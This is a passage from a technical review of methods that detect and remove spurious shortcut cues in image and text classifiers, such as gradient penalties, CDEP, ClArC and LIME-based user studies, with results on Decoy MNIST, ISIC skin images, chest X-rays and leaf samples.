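If the validation data contain the same cue as the training data, choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy tends to favour no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. In their tests, this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. In most experiments, this rule gave $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

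If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. The logistic case suggests that this happens because uniform predictions reduce the penalty to zero, and the cross-entropy is too small by comparison to move the network away from them.

The rule needs no disambiguating data, so it is one of the more useful parts of the method for a developer whose dataset is ambiguous. But the evidence that it works comes from test sets in which the experimenters had randomized the cue, and a developer using it on other data cannot check the result this way.

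### Finding another explanation

When nobody can supply a mask, Ross and colleagues propose to generate masks from the model itself. They first train a network without a penalty. For each example, they mark the parts of the input whose gradients are at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one, and train a second network with a penalty on the marked parts. They then add the second network's largest gradients to the mask and train a third:

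$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[\nabla_X \hat y \mid \theta_t\big].$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters of the network trained with mask $A_t$, and $M_c$ is the operation that marks the large gradients. With $c = 0.67$, a common choice in the experiments, $M_c$ typically marked 2–5% of the components. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert then chooses the network with the best reasons for its predictions, which means judging a handful of models after training instead of annotating thousands of examples before it.

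On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third was inaccurate and had noisy explanations, as expected with only two rules to find. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the baseline accuracy. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks were less accurate in training but more accurate on the test set, which lacked the Iris columns.

The procedure does not always move networks away from the cue. By the last repetition on Decoy MNIST, some networks had started to use the grey squares again, perhaps because the growing mask by then also covered much of the digits. A related problem arises if the first network relies on both the cue and the core feature, since its largest gradients may then include both. On a text dataset about atheism and Christianity, in which the researchers had planted no cue, test accuracy was unstable across repetitions.

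### A cue without a fixed position

A mask over pixels works for a grey square because the square and the digit are in different places. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested a harder case, ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test set. The digit's colour and shape are in the same pixels, so a mask over the colour would cover the whole digit.

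Their penalty, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), replaces gradients with a method that can score groups of inputs. For a chosen group $S$, contextual decomposition splits the network's logits into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x),$$

where $\beta_S$ is the contribution of the group and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. It computes the split layer by layer as the input passes through the network. CDEP converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax and adds their distance from a target to the loss, weighted by $\lambda$. For an irrelevant group, the target is zero importance.

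On ColorMNIST, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels. One pixel on its own can reveal the colour but not the shape, so the penalty left the network free to use combinations of pixels. They compared CDEP with the gradient penalty and with expected gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients over paths from other training examples to the input. The figures are average test accuracies over 30 runs:

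| Training | ColorMNIST | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% |

All three penalties stopped the network from relying on the shortcut in Decoy MNIST. On ColorMNIST, only CDEP did better than guessing, and it corrected the problem partially at most. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. The gradient penalty probably failed because changing a coloured pixel affects both colour and shape, so suppressing the gradient suppresses both.

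Rieger and colleagues note that converting the images to greyscale would easily solve the task. They kept the colours to measure how much the network relied on them. For a developer, greyscale conversion would be a far better fix than the penalty, and both require knowing that colour is irrelevant.

CDEP was also tested on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, with words planted as shortcuts. In one version, every positive training sentence contained the word "text" and every negative one the word "video". CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased test sentences from 56.6% to 75.4%. When "a" appeared only in positive sentences and "the" only in negative ones, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%. CDEP also helped when the planted words were rare. In a third version, "she" marked positive sentences and "he" negative ones, but only about 2% of the sentences contained either word. Accuracy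 on test sentences with these pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

Training with a penalty on gradients requires computing the gradient of a gradient. CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty when Rieger and colleagues trained a small network in full on Decoy MNIST, although they present it as the less computationally demanding method. One pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither, and CDEP also used more memory. CDEP has the advantage when the early layers of a large pretrained network stay fixed and only the last ones are trained. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes expected gradients, notes that contextual decomposition, on which CDEP relies, needs custom rules for each type of layer and may be difficult or impossible to apply to networks based on attention.

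### Wrong masks, partial masks and counterexamples

A penalty might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the mask, for instance by making the network smoother overall. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) checked this in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* by giving several methods deliberately bad masks. They used Decoy MNIST and Decoy FashionMNIST, a version with pictures of clothing on which an unrepaired network's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 58.3%.

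One of the methods, called counterexamples, is a data fix that uses the same masks. It adds copies of the training images in which the marked pixels have random values. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, first on the digits and then on the clothing:

| Method | Correct mask | Half the square | Mask elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 |
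| CDEP | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 |

The masks in the last column covered a small region that contained neither the square nor relevant parts of the picture, so they carried no useful information. The gradient penalty gained little from them. CDEP gained almost as much on the digits as it did from correct masks, and two thirds as much on the clothing. Information about the cue's location therefore can't explain most of CDEP's success on this benchmark, and Friedrich and colleagues presume that it fails the check. This also casts doubt on its 97.2% in the earlier comparison, though not directly on its ColorMNIST result, where the penalty worked differently.

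With correct masks on every image, counterexamples and the gradient penalty gave about the same accuracy on these datasets. The penalty did better when annotations were poor. If someone marks only half of the square, the other half still indicates the class in every counterexample, so the network can keep using it. With half the square marked, the gradient penalty lost little accuracy on the digits and about seven points on the clothing. It also needed only a few dozen annotated images to overcome the decoy, whereas counterexamples needed considerably more. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also needed few annotations in a version with a square in all four corners. Decoys had reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%, and feedback on 189 training images raised it to within 1.7 points of the original.

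Training the network's explanations to match the relevant pixels was less reliable than penalizing explanations that highlight the wrong region. One such matching method reached 96.6% on the digits but left the clothing classifier at 58.2%, no better than without a repair.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried to repair networks that had already learned the decoy, by switching each method on after 50 rounds of ordinary training. Counterexamples and the gradient penalty both restored accuracy, but CDEP did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered.

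Their measurements also show why an explanation alone is poor evidence that a classifier has been repaired. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced the share of the decoy's area highlighted by input gradients from 23.1% to zero. The share highlighted by LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%. Accuracy on randomized squares was fully restored, so LIME may have been highlighting pixels that no longer mattered. But without a randomized test set, a developer couldn't tell whether LIME or the gradients described the network more accurately.

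### A zero gradient and a remaining cue

A gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose a cue $a$ is always +1 or −1 and a network computes $\tanh(5a)$. The derivative is about 0.0009 at both values, so a gradient penalty has almost no effect, yet changing the cue from −1 to +1 moves the output from about −1 to about +1.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions. The analysis requires the derivative with respect to the cue to be zero at every training point, and derives a lower bound on how much the function can still vary with the cue elsewhere. The bound becomes small only if the function is very smooth in all directions, which may prevent it from fitting the core feature. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a network trained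 with a gradient penalty had a decision boundary that did not depend on the cue near each training point but curved between those points, and strong weight decay straightened it.

Their alternative trains the network to keep its answer when the marked pixels change by a larger amount:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

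Here $m_n$ is the mask for image $n$, $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ per pixel, and the maximum selects the most damaging change. A simpler version averages over random changes, which amounts to data augmentation inside the mask.

They tested both on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which a coloured decoy fills half of the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. The groups in their worst-group accuracy are the ten digits, without a division by cue:

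| Training | Average accuracy | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Group DRO | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Random changes | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |

The gradient penalty had fully restored accuracy on the original benchmark, but here it left more than a quarter of the images misclassified. Heo and colleagues inspected the gradients and found that the penalty had made the network insensitive to the decoy in absolute terms, but had also weakened its response to the digit. Robust training had nearly the opposite effect, leaving a strong response to the digit and some remaining response to the decoy.

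Perturbations work less well when there are many decoy pixels. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear case where $D$ irrelevant inputs each reveal the answer exactly and one core input has noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes of variance one, the core input gets $K/(K+D)$ of the total weight. With $K = 10$ and 390 decoy pixels, this is only 2.5%, because the model can average out the random changes over so many copies of the cue. A gradient penalty doesn't depend on sampling the changes, which helps explain why the two methods work much better together.

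These results also depended on validation images whose decoys did not match the digits. Heo and colleagues used these images to choose the settings for each method. A developer could not have done this if the decoys matched the digits in all the available data.

### Penalties without a mask and newer variants

In a linear model the input gradient is the weight, so the gradient penalty becomes ridge regression (a penalty on squared weights) applied to the masked inputs. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies how such penalties behave when nobody can separate the shortcuts from the useful features. The paper's model uses some known concepts, which the ridge penalty does not apply to, and further features extracted by a pretrained network. Some of these further features cause the outcome and others are shortcuts.

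Hong and colleagues show that the ridge penalty shrinks the weights on shortcuts, but also those on the unknown causal features. A penalty on absolute weights can be worse because, if a shortcut and a causal feature are perfectly correlated, it may keep either one and set the other to zero, and the data don't determine which. They also examine penalties that vary with an estimate of each feature's causal effect, which can fail when the estimates are inaccurate. The mask in a gradient penalty is therefore important because it distinguishes shortcuts from causal features, which a general preference for small weights does not.

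Some recent work uses explanations to change the training data instead of the loss. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a method that searches for compact image regions whose alteration changes the model's decision, and builds counterfactual training images from them. The paper argues against using class activation maps, a common type of heatmap, as guidance because they can be diffuse or inaccurate. The method is a data fix guided by explanations, like the counterexamples of Friedrich and colleagues, and it avoids the risk that a network learns to satisfy a penalty on its heatmap while still using the spurious cue.

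### What a planted cue cannot show

Experimenters who plant a cue already know it exists, so their experiments skip detection, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats as a step that must come before any mitigation. Their masks are also correct to the pixel unless deliberately corrupted, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people can supply such masks, and user studies are needed to establish that.

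The grey square in Decoy MNIST is also easy to penalize because it sits in a corner that rarely contains part of a digit, so a network can ignore the whole region and lose almost no accuracy. Natural cues often overlap with the core feature, as colour overlaps with the digit in ColorMNIST, where the best penalty reached 31% accuracy. Decoy MNIST also has only one planted cue, and once a network stops using it, the digit is the obvious remaining predictor. In photographs of skin, a network that stops using a coloured patch may start using a ruler or a dark corner instead, and penalties have had mixed results on these images.

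The experimenter also sets the difficulty of the benchmark. Unrepaired networks scored 55%, 60% and 79% in three studies that used the same grey square, and 15% when the decoy filled half of the image. Full recovery on one of these designs is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often the method would work on cues that nobody planted.

Experiments with planted cues are particularly unhelpful for choosing between fixing the model and fixing the data, because the code that writes the mask could just as easily paint over the square in every image. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty needs few annotations and tolerates incomplete ones, but these advantages matter only where such a program isn't available and a person has to mark each image by hand.

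## Artifacts in medical images and photographs

Real datasets contain shortcuts too, but nobody has recorded where they are, so a developer first has to find them. Classifiers that exploit these shortcuts are often called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

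### How researchers found the cues

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. Both recognized horses very accurately. To see which pixels mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the $d$ pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output:

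$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x).$$

The neural network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images to check whether the tag affected the answer. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

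Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so they also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group. The horse photographs fell into four groups. The classifier used the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs. SpRAy also showed that the neural network, which had seemed the sounder model, had learned to use the padding in aeroplane photographs. The software added this padding at the borders because the network accepts only square images, and in aeroplane photographs it was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

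Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They ranked the classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separated into groups, then looked for artifacts by eye. Among the 20 highest-ranked classes, the score predicted well which ones contained an artifact. Among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-ranked ones it was nearly useless, and a very low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artifacts. The artifacts they found included a watermark in Chinese characters on pictures of cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl). For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 groups contained valid pictures of trunks, and only the third showed what the researchers considered an artifact, men's bare upper bodies.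 The ranking therefore reduces how much a person has to inspect, but a person still has to decide what is spurious.

Spurious cues in medical images have been found in similar ways. The coloured patches in the ISIC skin images are plainly visible, and Rieger and colleagues saw from heatmaps that an ordinary network used them. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues that combined chest X-rays from different hospitals. The model often attributed importance to the patient's shoulder, which suggested that it was recognizing the hospital. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) mentions another case, from *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), in which models that estimate bone age relied on the size of the lead markers in the X-rays.

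### Explanation penalties on real images

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP, their penalty on contextual decomposition scores, on 21,654 ISIC images, 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant images do. To create masks for the patches, a program divided each image into segments and marked those whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. On darker skin, the same rule might well mark the skin itself.

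They started from a pretrained network and trained only its last layers. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs:

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but it beat a simple data fix that discards about half of the benign training images by only 0.01. Benign images are plentiful here, so discarding them does little harm. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP improved accuracy on decoy images even with uninformative masks, so a gain this small could come from general regularization. The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty, but it needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not try many settings.

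Every network scored higher on the full test set than on the images without patches. The network that never saw a patch in training has the same gap of 0.05, so the gap may arise because the patched lesions are easier to recognize as benign, rather than because the networks still used the patches. The dataset contains no malignant lesions with patches, so these scores don't measure the most dangerous error, which is calling a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it.

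In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) worked with a plant biologist on a dataset they had recorded themselves of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some inoculated with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. They trained one network on ordinary colour images and another on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which seemed suspicious because only about half of the inoculated samples had visible symptoms.

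The researchers computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to show which regions support a class, and clustered them as in SpRAy. For the hyperspectral network, the heatmaps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the agar in inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently in the two groups.

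The biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so a mask of the leaf was enough to annotate each image. The researchers then retrained the networks with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They had no test images without the agar cue, so they replaced the agar in the existing ones with a uniform value. The results for the hyperspectral network were:

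| Test images | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Agar replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Agar replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the original network did no better than guessing, while the retrained one kept most of its accuracy. The retrained network's heatmaps covered the leaf, often at the diseased spots. The penalty worked less well on the colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the heatmaps still covered part of the background with every setting the researchers tried. They attribute the difference to wavelengths beyond the visible range, which give the hyperspectral network more information about the leaf. A penalty can only make a network use the core feature if that feature is clear enough in the input.

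Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horse tags, using 1,470 training images from five of the PASCAL VOC classes. After training with the penalty, the network's heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only the horse class has tags, so the tag also helps identify horses in the test set. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the network no longer relying on the tag.

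### Fitting and removing an artifact direction

A mannequin head can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size, so masking it requires annotating each image separately. Anders and colleagues instead look for the artifact in a hidden layer. Their method, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), needs only example images labeled as with or without the artifact, and these labels can come from the SpRAy groups.

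The first step is to collect images with and without the artifact, preferably from the same class, so that the two sets do not also differ in what they depict. The second is to run them through the network up to a chosen layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, scaled to length one, give a direction $v$ called a concept activation vector. The network can then be repaired in two ways.

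Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activations $a$ whenever the network runs:

$$h(a) = a - v v^\top (a - z),$$

where $z$ is the mean activation of the images without the artifact. The formula gives every image the same value along $v$, namely the average of the clean images, and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. It works like the mean-ablation described earlier and needs no further training of the network. If clean images barely vary along $v$, it also leaves them almost unchanged.

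Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the same formula with the mean of the images that contain the artifact, to add the artifact to randomly chosen examples from every class. Fine-tuning the later layers on these examples makes them rely less on the artifact, because it no longer predicts the label. A-ClArC is similar to data augmentation, except that it can add the artifact in the hidden layer without changing the image. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) instead penalizes gradients in the hidden layer, much as Ross and colleagues penalized them at the pixels. Bareeva and colleagues list it among the fine-tuning methods.

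Anders and colleagues first tried A-ClArC on digits, colouring a fifth of the training images of one class. The original networks were about 99% accurate on similar test data, but some fell to 10% when every test digit had that colour. After fine-tuning, all the networks were almost as accurate on the coloured digits as on the ordinary test data.

On ImageNet, the results depended on the artifact. The researchers fine-tuned a network on 100 classes and pasted each artifact onto every validation image. A jigsaw pattern made the accuracy of a conventionally fine-tuned network collapse, and A-ClArC restored it to about 50%. A-ClArC also clearly helped with the Chinese watermark. A watermark on garbage trucks hardly affected either network, so there was little accuracy to restore.

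The results also depended on the layer. Simple artifacts in a fixed position, such as a border, were easiest to remove at or near the input, and the mannequin head at a deep layer. If the examples are too alike, the fitted direction can represent more than the artifact. All of the pictures with rounded corners also contained the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction represented both the corners and the stole. The heatmaps show that P-ClArC at a deep layer mostly reduced the relevance of the stole, which the network was supposed to recognize, while the relevance of the corners increased.

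The main numerical test of P-ClArC on ImageNet is weak evidence that it removes natural artifacts. For complex artifacts, Anders and colleagues could not easily edit the photographs, so they added the direction $v$ to the activations and then projected it out. For the mannequin head, adding $v$ at one layer reduced the average normalized output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection brought it back to 0.87. But because the projection removes the same direction that was added, the output would probably recover even if $v$ represented something other than the artifact. The researchers recognize this problem and use heatmaps to check what $v$ represents.

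*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) searches for groups of directions that contribute to the prediction in distinct ways, and subtracts the contribution of any group that encodes an artifact. One such group distinguished images with the Chinese watermark from others with an AUROC of 0.909. Subtracting its contribution would also remove some contributions unrelated to the watermark, especially negative ones.

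### Damage to other features and conditional removal

P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along the artifact direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this assumption on skin images from ISIC 2019, using plasters, skin markers and light reflections as the artifacts. They superimposed reflections on clean images to compare each image's activations with and without the artifact.

The fitted direction matched the real change in activations only moderately. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.62 for a direction estimated from how the activations covary with the artifact and 0.34 for one taken from a linear classifier's weights. Clean images varied considerably along the fitted direction. Pale skin and white patches of skin, which may matter for the diagnosis, produced high values. This is a real-network example of the leaky or shared direction described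 in the theory section.

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy, Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the network first predicts a class associated with the artifact or when a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. In their example, a horse classifier relies on the stripes of hurdles. Removing stripes could help it with horses, but stripes are a good way to recognize zebras, so the projection should be switched off when the network predicts "zebra".

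The table gives accuracy on ordinary images without artifacts, followed by accuracy on a test set in which every image has an added reflection:

| Network | No repair | Always project | Class condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.3% / 59.5% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

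Unconditional projection lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points, and in two of the three networks it also lowered accuracy on the images with reflections. Requiring both conditions avoided nearly all of the loss on clean images, but for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 it also lost most of the possible benefit. The class condition alone looks like the better compromise for these two networks. With the detector alone, ResNet-18 scored 46.2% on the images with reflections, which is lower than its score with no repair.

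The damage grows as more artifacts are removed. Bareeva and colleagues also tested artificial pictures of birds in ten classes, with ten background objects as artifacts for one class. Removing all ten directions reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. The class condition restored it to 93.3%. The conditions only limit how often the projection runs, so it can still distort the core feature when it does run. Removing a single direction may also leave some of the artifact's influence in place.

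### Do masks work by changing where a model looks?

The penalties on the skin and leaf images are based on the idea that a network generalizes better when it uses the region an expert would use. Viviano and colleagues began with the same assumption and tested it experimentally. If it is correct, training with masks should improve both accuracy and heatmaps.

Two tasks used real chest X-rays. The first was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources, PadChest and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. These proportions were reversed in the validation and test data. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.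 The masks for this task were boxes around the affected regions. The researchers also built versions of both datasets without the correlation.

They compared five ways of using the masks. The simplest shuffles all the pixels outside the mask during training and then tests on intact images. ActDiff, their own method, shows the network the intact image $x$ and its shuffled version $\tilde{x}$, and penalizes differences between their hidden activations $o$:

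$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde{x}) - o(x)\rVert_2 .$$

An adversarial method has the same goal and trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart. The other two methods are the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs.

To score a heatmap, Viviano and colleagues marked its strongest pixels, as many as there were in the mask. They then divided the area shared by the marked pixels and the mask by the total area that either covers. The table gives AUROC followed by this overlap for input gradients, averaged over ten training runs:

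| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |
| No mask, uncorrelated data | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.17 |

Masks often improved classification, but better heatmaps do not explain the improvement. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, most of the way to the 0.76 reached by the network trained on uncorrelated data, while its heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the masks. GradMask had the best overlap of the five methods but classified no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but the network trained with shuffled backgrounds had the highest AUROC of the five,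 even though its overlap was slightly lower than that of the network trained without masks.

That last network never saw an intact shoulder in training, so it could not have learned a shoulder's shape as a cue. Yet its heatmaps emphasized the shoulder more than the ordinary network's did. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar patterns outside it. If so, a bright shoulder in a heatmap is poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut there. A spurious cue can also lie inside the mask. If two hospitals expose their X-rays differently, the difference affects the lungs as well as the edges, and shuffling the pixels does not change their brightness.

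On an artificial dataset with a planted box, heatmaps and accuracy did improve together. Conclusions from planted cues may not carry over to real images, though, because the differences between two hospitals' images may not be confined to one location as a planted box is.

The experiment has limits, several of which Viviano and colleagues acknowledge. The datasets were small, the correlations were strong, and all the real data were medical. The gradient penalty may also have performed poorly partly because of its settings. The search covered strengths from 0.0001 to 10, while Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, although the right scale depends on the network and the images. Viviano and colleagues also chose the settings on validation data with the reversed correlation, so they relied on disambiguating data. Finally, the masks could reduce performance when there was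 no spurious correlation to remove. On the uncorrelated data, ActDiff reduced AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

Masks may still be useful despite these results, and heatmaps can reveal a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to find the horse tag, then confirmed with edits that the classifier relied on it. But even if a heatmap has moved to the right place after a repair, the classifier's answers still need to be tested.

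### Measuring a repair when the cue's effect is unknown

On ordinary test data, the cue usually still predicts the label. Anders and colleagues point out that successful removal should then reduce measured accuracy, and that this drop is hard to distinguish from the effect of disrupting the network. In the study by Bareeva and colleagues, for example, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on real skin images with artifacts fell from 83.9% to 58.9% when the projection ran under both conditions. The network may have lost a helpful cue, or the projection may have damaged its representation of the lesion. The sample is also small, probably only 56 images, since all the accuracies reported for it are multiples of 1/56.

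Editing the images can separate the two explanations. A developer can run the original and repaired networks on the same photographs with and without the tag. The change in the repaired network's output when the tag is removed measures how much it still relies on the tag. The difference between the two networks on the untagged photographs shows whether the repair helped or harmed recognition of the horse. Replacing the agar was a test of this kind, but a leaf on a uniform background looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone.

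Viviano and colleagues avoided artificial images by selecting real ones so that the correlation reversed. This measures performance on real images, but it changes everything that differs between the two hospitals at once, including the patients and the equipment. It also requires examples of every combination of label and spurious feature. The ISIC dataset has no malignant lesions with patches, so someone would have to photograph one or paste a patch onto an existing image.

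These tests measure how a classifier uses a cue, but they don't show whether it should use it. The agar under the inoculated leaves may have looked different because of the infection, which would make it a real sign of disease in that laboratory. The biologist ruled it out because it was not part of the plant. That was clearly the right decision for a classifier meant for leaves in a field, where there is no agar. But she made it from her knowledge of the task, and the 99% accuracy on the original images would have been a reason to keep using the agar.

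## Studies of whether people can spot the cue

The plant biologist could rule out the agar because heatmaps had highlighted it and she knew it was not part of the leaf. Most internal fixes need someone who can notice the cue and recognize that it is irrelevant. Several studies have tested how well people do this, using models whose faults the researchers already knew.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

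Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on a classifier they had deliberately made bad. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as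 a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from seeing them a second time. Both errors also suggested that the classifier was using snow, and 12 students had suspected this from the predictions alone. A developer with ambiguous validation data would not see such errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to repair a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on similar posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because the posts contain cues such as headers and authors' names. Crowd workers saw ten posts with up to ten highlighted words each and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never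 saw, improved over three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each. The workers had no training in machine learning, but highlighted words are easy to judge because each word is itself a feature.

### Suspected cues and unknown cues

Checking a heatmap for a suspected cue is easier than using it to discover one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested the easier task in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every bird in a dataset on a sky background and every dog in front of bamboo, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. On backgrounds alone, the network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy.

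The researchers compared the network's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For 13 of 15 heatmap methods, the score was between 0.44 and 0.70. Someone who suspected that the network relied on the background could therefore find evidence of this in most of the heatmaps.

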